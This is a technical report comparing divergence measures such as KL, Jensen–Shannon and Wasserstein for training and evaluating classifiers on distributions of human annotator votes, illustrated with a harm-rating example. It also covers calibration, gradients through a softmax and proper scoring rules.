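# Divergence measures for training and testing models against human disagreement

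## Why models are trained on disagreement, and what calibration means there

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels, such as marking comments as toxic or harmless. It learns from examples labelled by people (raters, or annotators), who often disagree. Most projects train only on the label with the most votes. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on annotation from 2020 to 2025, argue that this practice treats disagreement as technical noise. Other researchers train the classifier to predict the share of votes each label receives. To compare the predicted shares with the actual ones, they need a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Kullback–Leibler divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance are common choices, and they do not all favour the same predictions.

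Suppose ten raters score one chatbot reply for harm, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). Four give it a 1, one a 2, none a 3, one a 4 and four a 5, so the shares are (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.4). The majority label, the one with the most votes, is a tie between 1 and 5, so an eleventh rater could decide whether the reply is labeled harmless or very harmful. The average is 3, the one score that no rater chose. A reply that all ten raters scored 3 would have the same average. Dividing the scale into "safe" and "unsafe" also produces a tie, with five raters on each side. All three summaries omit that the raters split into two opposing groups, which is probably what a moderator would most want to know.

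The observed vote shares are the item's soft label. They estimate the unobserved annotator distribution, which is the share of a defined population of raters who would give each label to the item. The estimate's accuracy depends on the number of votes per item, m, which is 10 here.

Entropy condenses the spread into one number, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ for shares p₁ to p₅. It is zero when everyone agrees and highest when the votes spread evenly. The harm item has an entropy of 1.19 in natural logarithms, out of a maximum of 1.61 for five labels. But entropy ignores the order of the labels, so shares of (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0) also give 1.19, even though eight of those ten raters put the reply at the harmless end.

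A modern classifier already produces a probability for each label, which is the form needed to represent disagreement among annotators. The network computes one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 1.4, 0, −5, 0 and 1.4 become roughly (0.40, 0.10, 0.001, 0.10, 0.40). Usually a second step then picks the most probable label and ignores the rest.

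Training on the majority label sets the target to 1 for the winning label and 0 for every other label. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, penalize the model for each future vote by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that vote. The expected penalty is then the cross-entropy between the human distribution and the predicted one, so an all-or-nothing target is optimal only if nobody would ever choose another label. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, go further and argue that where raters legitimately disagree, the vote distribution is itself the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. On an item that splits 60–40, they prefer a model that reports 60% to one that reports certainty, although both get the same accuracy score. Their argument holds for the distribution across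 all annotators, but it is too strong for ten votes, which are still a sample. It also depends heavily on which disagreements count as legitimate.

### Where disagreement comes from

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) made an early and influential case that disagreement carries information. They asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expresses between two terms. The workers all agreed on a sentence describing antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, but they split between "treats" and "prevents" on one about using DDT against typhus-carrying insects during a wartime shortage of antibiotics. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement can point to a vague sentence, labels that people cannot tell apart, or a worker doing a bad job. They also found that stricter guidelines raised agreement without raising quality, because they pushed people into choices they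 did not believe in.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) used the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. Plank avoids "disagreement" because the word implies that two views cannot both hold.

Later taxonomies divide the sources of disagreement slightly differently. In *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), an error means the rater did not follow the instructions, ambiguity means the instructions do not determine the answer, and subjectivity means the answer depends on the rater's values or beliefs. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) adds ambiguity in the input. For example, whether a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, and the text alone may not reveal that.

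The harm item's shares could have several causes. Some raters may have read the scale backwards. The reply may be dangerous to one kind of user and harmless to another, with nothing to show which kind asked. Or all ten raters may have understood the item and the scale but disagreed about what counts as harm. A model that reproduces the shares will reproduce any misreadings as well as the raters' actual views.

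Some of the spread in human labels is error. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label 500 sentence pairs and explain each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They accepted about 89% of their own. Removing labels when annotators had rejected all their own explanations for them reduced the average number of distinct labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained. These were careful annotators, mostly master's students in computational linguistics, and ordinary raters may be noisier. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

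There is less evidence on toxic language. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had annotators review their disagreements about what 47 English Reddit comments implied. All annotators had originally given the same answer for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After errors were corrected and compatible answers were counted as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question, and the paper attributes most of the remaining disagreement to differences of perspective. The annotators already agreed on the basic questions about these 47 comments, including whether they were toxic, so the exercise leaves out the kind of dispute that the harm item represents.

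Annotators can disagree even when they are confident in their labels. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, collected a confidence rating from 1 to 6 with every label. When five annotators agreed about a pair of sentences, their average confidence was 5.39, and when they split three to two, it was still 4.67. Many of the annotators who disagreed had read the same text differently and were fairly sure of their reading.

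Raters' values and backgrounds matter most for the judgments that safety work depends on. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), and raters who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm found them more offensive (0.45). Two teams that recruit different raters could therefore collect quite different soft labels for the same post, even if every rater follows the instructions.

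This is why the definition of the annotator distribution includes a specific population. A soft label describes the pool that voted, so a model that matches the label perfectly has matched that pool. Datasets often describe their pools poorly. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that give both the demographics and the geographic or cultural background of their raters, and found eight. In the datasets they examined, roughly 10% of items were likely to pass as safe unless the pool adequately represented different cultures.

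Even with recruitment by quota, two pools of raters with the same demographic profile can still vote differently. In the same analysis, a rater's cultural zone accounted for only about 5% of the variance between raters on average, and age, gender and ethnicity together accounted for about as much. *Who and What?* (2026) traces much of the variation to how individual raters react to particular items, more than to the raters' characteristics alone.

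### The two datasets that most studies use

Studying any of this requires many votes per item, and most datasets have few. With five votes, a label's share of the votes can only change in steps of 0.2. Two datasets have far more votes per item, and much of the experimental evidence comes from them.

Peterson and colleagues built CIFAR-10H from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. They recruited 2,571 people online, each of whom sorted 200 images, and gathered 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. They liked the low resolution because it makes people's answers vary, but most of the images are still easy to classify. Singh and colleagues picked 1,103 images to cover the whole range of disagreement and still measured a mean entropy of only 0.24, against 0.59 for the sentence pairs of ChaosNLI.

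ChaosNLI comes from Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. In natural language inference, a rater reads a context and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Nie and colleagues took 3,113 pairs from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, choosing those whose majority label had won only three of the original five votes, and collected 100 new votes for each. (They also covered 1,532 items from a related task, in which raters choose the likelier of two explanations.)

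Some pairs were truly contested. One context describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement says the person is "falling to safety". Fifty raters chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. On other pairs, the original five votes were misleading. Three of five raters had accepted that a woman wearing headphones on a bench is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new raters called the statement neutral. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs.

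The spread of votes was reproducible. Nie and colleagues had a separate group of people label 200 items from each part of the dataset, again with 100 votes per item, and the KL divergence between the two groups' votes was about 0.04. No model they tested got below 0.46. Those models date from 2020 and none had been trained on vote distributions, so the gap shows how much room for improvement there was then, but little about what models can do now.

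Neither dataset looks much like the harm item. Their labels have no order, so they cannot show whether a measure should penalize confusing 1 with 5 more than confusing 1 with 2. Their raters disagree about blurry pictures and the meaning of sentences, and seldom about what is right or harmful. Nie and colleagues also blocked raters who did badly on items with near-unanimous answers. This is a reasonable way to filter out inattentive raters in a language task, but it is riskier on a safety question, where it could remove people who hold a minority view.

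### What calibration can mean

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its stated probabilities imply. For a classifier, calibration is usually measured on its top answer. Of 100 predictions made with probability 0.9, 90 should be correct. Expected calibration error is the standard summary of the gap between stated probability and accuracy, but it has its own problems on contested items.

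If a tie-break decides whether the correct answer to the harm item is 1 or 5, then testing whether the model was correct mostly tests the tie-break. Calibration can instead be defined by counting votes. A model is calibrated to the annotator distribution if, among items to which it gives probability p of a label, a share p of the rater votes are for that label. For example, if a calibrated model puts the probability of a 5 at 0.4 for each of 50 replies, and each reply has ten votes, about 200 of the 500 votes should be 5s.

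Calibration is a weak requirement. If half of those replies drew eight 5s each and the other half drew none, the total would still be 200, and the model would be perfectly calibrated at 0.4 while being wrong about every reply. Calibration is a property of a collection of items, so a separate measure, a divergence, is needed to compare a prediction with the votes on one item.

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers use the same output probabilities to represent two different things: how people would vote, and how likely the model is to be wrong. Suppose a model gives 0.2 to each of the five harm scores. Raters might really scatter evenly across the scale, or the reply might be in a dialect that hardly appears in the training data, leaving the model unable to predict how they would vote. More votes would only confirm the split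 in the first case but might reveal a near-consensus in the second, so the sensible response depends on which explanation is right.

A model's estimate can also be reliable when people disagree sharply. Suppose it predicts (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.4) after training on hundreds of similar replies that divided people in just that way. The human uncertainty is then large and the uncertainty about the estimate is small. Statisticians call the first kind aleatoric, meaning that it belongs to the data and more training will not remove it, and the second epistemic, meaning that better data or a better model could reduce it. Ordinary training produces a single estimate for each input, without a measure of how reliable that estimate is.

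Baan and colleagues recommend using the output distribution to represent the human votes and measuring the model's own uncertainty with other tools, such as an ensemble of several models trained separately on the same task. If all the models predict roughly the harm item's two-camp split, that split is probably a reliable estimate. If one predicts nearly all 1s and another nearly all 5s, their average may look the same, but it is unreliable.

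### Predicting the group or predicting each rater

A model can also be trained to predict either the distribution of annotators' answers or each annotator's own answer. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, ran a competition with a separate task for each. For one of its datasets, annotators rated how close two questions are in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", the four annotators answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. In the soft-label task, a system had to predict the distribution, which here is a quarter of the votes on each of those four scores. In the perspectivist task, it had to predict each annotator's score, such as the third annotator's 5.

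Predictions of individual ratings can be combined into a prediction of the group's distribution, and two of the competing teams built their distributions this way. Individual ratings cannot be recovered from the distribution, because it does not record who gave which rating. If all the 5s on the harm item came from one country and all the 1s from another, the item's soft label would be the same as if both countries had given a mix of 5s and 1s. For some safety decisions, this lost information may matter most. The comparison of divergences that follows concerns the group's distribution, so it can show how well a model predicts the share of people who gave each rating, but not how well it predicts who they were.

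## What each divergence rewards

Let p be the human distribution for an item, q the predicted distribution and K the number of labels. For the harm item, p = (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.4) and K = 5. Lower values are better on every measure. Measures that use natural logarithms are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

### The formulas

Soft cross-entropy, −Σ pₖ log qₖ, is the average logarithmic penalty per vote. Because the raters disagree, even a perfect prediction has a penalty equal to the entropy of p, which is 1.19 for the harm item. Subtracting that entropy leaves the KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ). The model cannot change the entropy of p, so training on soft cross-entropy is equivalent to training on KL divergence. Singh and colleagues train on the first and report the second, so their training loss and their evaluation reward the same predictions.

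KL divergence changes if p and q are swapped. The swapped version is the reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ), and many papers call the original "forward KL". Forward KL is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a label that some rater chose. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so in practice the value is finite but can be very large. Reverse KL is infinite if the model gives any probability to a label that nobody chose. No rater gave the harm item a 3, so even the near-perfect softmax output (0.40, 0.10, 0.001, 0.10, 0.40) has an infinite reverse KL. Using reverse KL on raw vote shares requires replacing the zeros with small positive numbers, and the score then depends partly on how small they are.

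Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both infinities by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, r = (p + q)/2. The formula is ½ KL(p‖r) + ½ KL(q‖r). The midpoint is positive wherever either distribution is, so the result is always finite, with a maximum of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) uses base-2 logarithms, which makes the maximum 1.

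Manhattan distance, Σ |pₖ − qₖ|, runs from 0 to 2. Half of it is the share of votes that the prediction puts on the wrong labels. Kurniawan and colleagues report the remaining share, Σ min(pₖ, qₖ), as "soft accuracy", so a soft accuracy of 0.7 means that the model placed 70% of the votes correctly. The Brier score against the vote shares, Σ (pₖ − qₖ)², also runs from 0 to 2. Scoring the prediction against each vote separately and averaging adds 1 − Σ pₖ², a constant that the model cannot change. For the harm item, it is 0.66.

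All the measures so far ignore the order of the labels, but the Wasserstein distance and the ranked probability score use it. Let Pₙ be the share of raters who gave a score of n or lower, and Qₙ the model's prediction of that share. Turning one distribution into the other means moving |Pₙ − Qₙ| of the probability across the boundary between n and n + 1. If neighbouring scores are one step apart, the Wasserstein distance is therefore Σ |Pₙ − Qₙ| over the K − 1 boundaries, as Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*. The ranked probability score squares each gap instead, giving Σ (Pₙ − Qₙ)². *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2016) proposed the same squared form as a training loss for ordered classes.

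| Measure | Range with five labels | Symmetric | Effect of zeros | Uses label order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft cross-entropy | entropy of p to ∞ | no | infinite if q is 0 on a label with votes | no |
| KL divergence | 0 to ∞ | no | infinite if q is 0 on a label with votes | no |
| Reverse KL | 0 to ∞ | no | infinite if q is above 0 on a label without votes | no |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0 to 0.69 | yes | always finite | no |
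| Manhattan | 0 to 2 | yes | always finite | no |
| Brier | 0 to 2 | yes | always finite | no |
| Wasserstein | 0 to 4 | yes | always finite | yes |
| Ranked probability score | 0 to 4 | yes | always finite | yes |

Leonardelli and colleagues, who organised the 2025 competition on learning from disagreement, scored unordered labels with Manhattan distance and rating scales with Wasserstein distance.

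### Two wrong predictions for the harm item

Suppose one model predicts A = (0.1, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.1) for the harm item and another predicts B = (0.7, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1). Prediction A has the right balance between the two ends of the scale but moves most of the extreme votes one step inwards. Prediction B gets scores 2, 3 and 4 exactly right but moves three of the four 5s to 1.

| Measure | A | B | Better score |
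|---|---|---|---|
| Soft cross-entropy | 2.03 | 1.52 | B |
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 0.33 | B |
| Reverse KL | 0.83 | 0.25 | B |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.19 | 0.07 | B |
| Manhattan | 1.2 | 0.6 | B |
| Brier | 0.36 | 0.18 | B |
| Wasserstein | 0.6 | 1.2 | A |
| Ranked probability score | 0.18 | 0.36 | A |

The raw KL terms pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) can be negative, which makes it hard to see how much each label contributes to the total. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, adds qₖ − pₖ to each term. These additions sum to zero, so the total stays the same, and every term is now zero or positive. For B, the missing 5s then contribute 0.25 and the surplus 1s contribute 0.08. For A, the missing 1s and 5s contribute 0.25 each, and the surplus 2s and 4s contribute 0.16 each. KL penalizes an underestimated label more than an equally overestimated one. A's total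 is larger because A has more wrong labels than B.

KL divergence does not account for how far votes move along the rating scale. Moving 0.3 of the correct distribution from the 5s to the 4s gives a KL divergence of 0.42, and so does moving it from the 5s to the 2s. The Wasserstein distance is 0.3 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

A content reviewer who sees only prediction B would think the reply is mostly harmless, with two raters in ten on the harmful side (a score of 4 or 5), when the actual figure is five in ten. If the platform escalates any reply that at least 30% of raters would put on the harmful side, it would escalate this one under A, which predicts that share exactly, but not under B. However, A shows a mild dispute between raters who mostly chose 2 or 4, when the real raters were mostly at the extremes. Both predictions also put the share of 5s at 0.1 instead of 0.4,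 so either would mislead a reviewer whose policy depends on that score.

A better score from KL, Jensen–Shannon, Manhattan or Brier means that the model more closely predicted the share of raters who chose each label. A better Wasserstein distance or ranked probability score means that it more closely predicted the share of raters on each side of a cutoff, with the errors added up over all possible cutoffs. Most moderation rules use such a cutoff, which is a fair argument for using Wasserstein distance or ranked probability score on harm scales.

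Wasserstein distance is often criticized, with good reason, for treating the steps between scores as equal, when the step from 3 to 4 may matter far more than the step from 1 to 2. Here, A gets the better score whatever weights the steps have, because B is off by 0.3 at all four boundaries, while A is off by 0.3 at two of them and exact at the other two.

The ordered measures can reward predictions that are too spread out. Ignatev and colleagues worried that a loss built on cumulative shares might not penalize "blurry or smeared" predictions enough, because local errors can cancel out as the shares add up. On the harm item, for example, a flat prediction of 0.2 for every score puts a fifth of the raters on a 3, which none of them chose. Its Wasserstein distance is still 0.6, the same as A's, and its ranked probability score of 0.10 is better than A's.

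Jensen–Shannon scores can also overstate how well a prediction matches the raters. Kurniawan and colleagues prove that soft accuracy never exceeds one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits. In their example, the raters split evenly and a model predicts (0.2, 0.8). Soft accuracy is 0.7, but one minus the divergence is above 0.9. Prediction B moves three raters in ten from one end of the scale to the other and shows the same gap, with a soft accuracy of 0.7 but a Jensen–Shannon score of 0.90.

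### A perfect prediction wins on every measure

These conflicts concern wrong predictions. If a researcher knows p exactly and the model can output any distribution, all eight measures reach their minimum at q = p.

Manhattan distance and the Brier score are zero only when q = p, because both are sums of nonnegative terms that vanish only when pₖ = qₖ. The Wasserstein distance and the ranked probability score are zero only when the cumulative shares match at every boundary. The individual shares then match too, since they are differences between neighbouring cumulative shares. For KL divergence, the proof uses Amos's version of the sum, in which each term is pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) + qₖ − pₖ. Because log x is never more than x − 1, each term is never negative, and it is zero only when qₖ = pₖ. Swapping p and q proves the same for reverse KL. Jensen–Shannon divergence is an average of two KL divergences,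 so it is zero only when p and q both equal their midpoint, and hence each other. Soft cross-entropy is KL plus a constant, so it is lowest only when q = p.

The choice of measure affects a trained model only if something prevents the model from matching p. The model may be too inflexible to give every item its own distribution. Training may stop early or stall. Or the targets may be noisy, because with few votes per item the observed shares scatter around p.

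Singh and colleagues dispute this for reverse KL. In arguing for forward KL, they claim that for p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), reverse KL is minimized at (1, 0, 0), the majority label. But reverse KL is log(1/0.6), or 0.51, at (1, 0, 0), 0.23 at (0.9, 0.08, 0.02), and zero at p. The majority label is not a local minimum either, because moving a little probability off it always lowers the value. *SelecTKD* (2025) finds that, in general, both directions of KL are minimized at q = p, and that reverse KL is strictly convex in q, so it has no other minimum.

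The mistake probably comes from looking at only half of the formula. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, split reverse KL into −Σ qₖ log pₖ minus the entropy of q. The first term alone is smallest at (1, 0, 0), where all the probability is on the most popular label. But subtracting the entropy lowers the value as q spreads out, and the full expression is smallest at q = p. The other measures share this optimum with forward KL, so Singh and colleagues are wrong to conclude that forward KL is the only measure consistent with matching the full distribution, though there are better reasons to prefer it.

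### When reverse KL does favour one label

Reverse KL still favors a single peak when the model is restricted (researchers call it "mode-seeking", and forward KL "mode-covering"). *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, gives an exact result for a target made of separate components when the model may reproduce only one of them. Reverse KL is then −log w for a component of weight w, so it is lowest for the heaviest component. For example, if a model could only ever output a single label and the target were (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), reverse KL would be 0.51 for the majority label, as above, and 1.20 and 2.30 for the others. Forward KL would be infinite for all three.

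*TMPO* (2026), on training image generators, goes further and says that under reverse KL a model can collapse to one mode "without penalty". That is true of the individual terms, since a label with qₖ = 0 adds nothing to the sum, but false of the total, because the dropped probability has to move to the remaining labels. If a model drops labels that hold a share s of the votes and keeps the rest in proportion, the reverse KL is −log(1 − s). This is 0.51 for dropping all the 5s from the harm item, 0.11 for dropping a 10% minority, and 0.01 for dropping a 1% minority. Forward KL is infinite in each case. Reverse KL therefore penalizes a model very little for ignoring a small minority, which is a poor property if that minority is the group that a post attacks.

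A small enough KL divergence in either direction rules this out. *TMPO* cites Pinsker's inequality, which implies that no label's probability can be off by more than √(KL/2). A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore limits every error to 0.1. The same bound holds for reverse KL, although *TMPO* presents it as an advantage of forward KL.

The usual picture of mode-seeking comes from fitting bell curves, and it describes models that output only a mean and a spread. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) fits a single Gaussian to a target with several peaks. Under forward KL, the best fit takes the target's overall mean and variance, and it can put a lot of probability where the target has little. Under reverse KL, it settles on one peak. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) shows the same for a two-peaked target, where reverse KL has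 a local minimum near each peak. On the harm item, a one-peaked model would centre on 3, a score nobody gave, under forward KL, and on one camp's scores under reverse KL. The picture does not describe an ordinary classifier's prediction for a single item, because a softmax over five scores has a separate output for each score and can represent both camps.

For a softmax classifier, the more realistic restriction is that some items look alike to it. Suppose a model cannot tell three replies apart, and 10%, 10% and 70% of raters would call them unsafe. It has to give all three the same probability of "unsafe". Minimizing the average of each measure over the three replies gives different answers:

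| Measure | Best shared probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| KL, Brier, ranked probability score | 0.30 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.26 |
| Reverse KL | 0.23 |
| Manhattan, Wasserstein | 0.10 |

If the three replies have equal numbers of votes, 30% of all votes are "unsafe". Only the measures in the first row give a model that is calibrated to the annotator distribution, because their best answer is the mean of the three shares. Manhattan and Wasserstein distance add up absolute errors, so their best answer is the median, which doesn't reflect how strongly raters objected to the third reply. Reverse KL averages the logarithms of the probabilities, so one very small share lowers the answer a lot. If the first two shares were 1% instead of 10%, 24% of all votes would be "unsafe", but the reverse KL answer would be about 6%. This argument for forward KL is much stronger than the one Singh and colleagues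 give, and it applies equally to the Brier score.

Zucchet and Linderman study the same problem on a larger scale in distillation, where a "student" model learns to match the output distribution of a "teacher" model. In this report, the human distribution takes the teacher's place. They prove that once a student with a softmax output has converged on forward KL, its average entropy on the training data equals the teacher's average entropy plus the remaining KL divergence. A student that cannot match its teacher is therefore more uncertain on average. The three replies fit this rule. The raters' average entropy is 0.42, the shared prediction of 0.30 has an entropy of 0.61, and the difference of 0.19 is the remaining KL divergence. A limited classifier trained on soft labels should therefore overstate disagreement on average, at least if it is trained to convergence, though training often stops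 earlier.

Reverse KL has no such rule. Zucchet and Linderman trained a small softmax model on up to thousands of random inputs, each with its own target distribution over 64 tokens. Reverse KL usually left the student less uncertain than the teacher, but it too raised the entropy when there were too many inputs to fit or the targets were very spread out. (It also raises the entropy for the three replies, to 0.54.) They also tried a weighted form of Jensen–Shannon divergence that runs from forward KL at one end to reverse KL at the other. Early in training, entropy fell smoothly as they moved the weight towards reverse KL. At convergence, it dropped abruptly at an intermediate weight, so choosing a weight between the two ends may not give an entropy between theirs.

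It is uncertain how much of this carries over to classifiers with only a few labels. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the shared optimum assumes a student with enough capacity and exact optimization, which rarely holds for language models with large vocabularies. Five harm scores are a much easier target than a full vocabulary. In *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021) compared the two directions in reinforcement learning, using distributions over possible actions. Reverse KL sometimes settled on a suboptimal solution when actions were continuous, but the choice of direction made no significant difference when actions were discrete. Predicting votes is a different task, but these results suggest that the problems come mostly from the restriction on the model, and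 that the direction of KL matters less when that restriction is mild.

### Gradients through a softmax

The measures also differ in how they correct a model during training. A network adjusts the scores zₖ that enter the softmax, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each score. Raising zₖ slightly raises qₖ at the rate qₖ(1 − qₖ) and lowers every other qⱼ at the rate qₖqⱼ. So if gₖ is the rate at which a loss changes with the probability qₖ, the gradient with respect to the score is

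qₖ (gₖ − Σ qⱼ gⱼ).

Because the gradient is multiplied by qₖ, it vanishes when the model assigns label k a probability near zero, unless gₖ grows fast enough to compensate.

For soft cross-entropy, gₖ is −pₖ/qₖ, which grows fast enough to cancel the factor qₖ and leaves a gradient of qₖ − pₖ. For reverse KL, gₖ is log(qₖ/pₖ) + 1, which gives a gradient of qₖ [log(qₖ/pₖ) − KL(q‖p)]. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) states both results. The logarithm grows as qₖ shrinks, but far too slowly to offset the factor qₖ. Amos derives the gradient for Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½ qₖ [log(qₖ/rₖ) − KL(q‖r)], which has the same weakness. For the Brier score, gₖ is 2(qₖ − pₖ), and for Manhattan distance it is +1 or −1, depending on whether qₖ is too high or too low. The two ordered measures add up similar terms over the boundaries at or above label k. These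 terms are signs for the Wasserstein distance and twice the gaps Qₙ − Pₙ for the ranked probability score. In all four cases gₖ is bounded, so the gradient shrinks in direct proportion to qₖ.

The raters split evenly when the harm scale is divided into "safe" and "unsafe", which makes this a simple case. The table shows the gradient on the "unsafe" score when the model gives that label a probability of 0.3 and when it gives it 0.001. A negative value means training will raise the score.

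| Loss | "Unsafe" at 0.3 | "Unsafe" at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft cross-entropy | −0.20 | −0.499 |
| Reverse KL | −0.18 | −0.007 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.05 | −0.003 |
| Brier | −0.17 | −0.002 |
| Manhattan | −0.42 | −0.002 |
| Wasserstein | −0.21 | −0.001 |
| Ranked probability score | −0.08 | −0.001 |

The second prediction is much worse than the first. Soft cross-entropy corrects it more strongly, but every other loss corrects it less. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) describes the same effect in language models, where the cross-entropy term produces large corrective gradients whenever the student gives too little probability to tokens the teacher supports.

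A higher learning rate would not fix the other losses, because it would scale up the gradients in both columns and the confidently wrong items would still count for little beside the rest of the training batch. A fresh classifier usually starts with fairly even probabilities, so it may rarely have this problem. A classifier already trained on majority labels is more likely to have it, because it starts confident on the items where raters disagree.

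This also explains why the claim about (1, 0, 0) can look true in practice. If training on p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) begins at (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), the reverse KL gradient on the second label's score is −0.006, compared with −0.299 for soft cross-entropy. With reverse KL, the model would stay close to the majority label for a long time, and an experimenter who stopped early might well conclude that the loss had reached its minimum.

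Close to p, the divergences differ very little. Zucchet and Linderman show that the two directions of KL then have the same gradient to a first approximation, and that the gradient of Jensen–Shannon divergence points the same way but is a quarter of the size. Amos finds that standard code can compute these tiny gradients wrongly because it subtracts numbers that have already been rounded, in examples where scores differ by around one part in a hundred million. Ten votes give a share only to the nearest 0.1, so rounding error in the code is unlikely to decide which divergence works best on human labels.

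The persistence of soft cross-entropy is a drawback when a vote is a mistake. If one of ten raters read the scale backwards, the target gives that rater's label a share of 0.1, and the gradient keeps pulling the model towards 0.1 however firmly it has learned from similar items that the label is wrong. The bounded losses would have little effect on such a model, whether the tenth rater was wrong or right.

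## What few votes per item do to losses and scores

A soft label built from a handful of votes is a noisy estimate, even if no rater makes a mistake. According to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026), most language benchmarks collect only three to five votes per item. Suppose 30% of people would call a chatbot reply unsafe. Five randomly chosen raters will all vote "safe" 17% of the time, cast one "unsafe" vote 36% of the time, cast two 31% of the time, and produce an "unsafe" majority 16% of the time.

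All the divergences are zero when the prediction equals the target, but here the target is the sample of votes, not the annotator distribution. Minimizing the average over many samples still leads a model to the annotator distribution for some divergences, but for others it leads to a different distribution, and adding training items does not correct this.

### Proper scoring rules

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the theory that separates the two groups. A scoring rule grades a forecast against a single outcome, such as one rater's vote. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes votes follow a distribution p can expect the best score by reporting p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the vote), the Brier score and the ranked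 probability score are all strictly proper.

Each strictly proper rule yields a divergence, which is the expected penalty for reporting q minus the expected penalty for reporting p. Log loss, for example, yields KL divergence. But many divergences do not come from any proper rule. Gneiting and Raftery cite the statistician Leonard Savage's result that a symmetric divergence on two labels can come from a proper rule only if it is a linear function of the squared difference between the two probabilities. The Brier score's divergence meets this condition, but Jensen–Shannon divergence, Manhattan distance and Wasserstein distance, which are also symmetric, do not.

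When the labels are finite in number and the rule is smooth, its divergence is a Bregman divergence. To build one, take a strictly convex function F and measure how far F at the target t lies above its tangent at the prediction q:

D(t, q) = F(t) − F(q) − Σ F′ₖ(q)(tₖ − qₖ).

F(t) = Σ tₖ log tₖ gives KL divergence, and F(t) = Σ tₖ² gives the Brier score. Summing the squares of the cumulative shares gives the ranked probability score.

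Now let t be a noisy soft label whose average over samples is p. The only term that contains both t and q is linear in t, so averaging over samples replaces t with p there, and

average of D(t, q) = average of D(t, p) + D(p, q).

The first term on the right does not depend on q, so the best prediction is q = p, however few votes each label has. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005) proves this for every Bregman loss. It also proves the converse under mild conditions, that if the best prediction is always the average of the target, the loss must be a Bregman loss.

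### Training on one vote, then on five

Suppose a classifier cannot tell a large set of replies apart, 30% of people would call each one unsafe, and each has one vote. The classifier has to give them all the same probability of "unsafe", q. Three in ten of the votes are "unsafe", so the expected losses are:

- Log loss: −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q). The slope is −0.3/q + 0.7/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.30.
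- Brier score: 2[0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q²]. The slope is 4(q − 0.3), also zero at 0.30. With two labels the ranked probability score is half the Brier score, so it has the same minimum.
- Manhattan distance: 0.3 × 2(1 − q) + 0.7 × 2q = 0.6 + 0.8q. This rises with q, so the minimum is at q = 0. The Wasserstein distance is half as large and has the same minimum.
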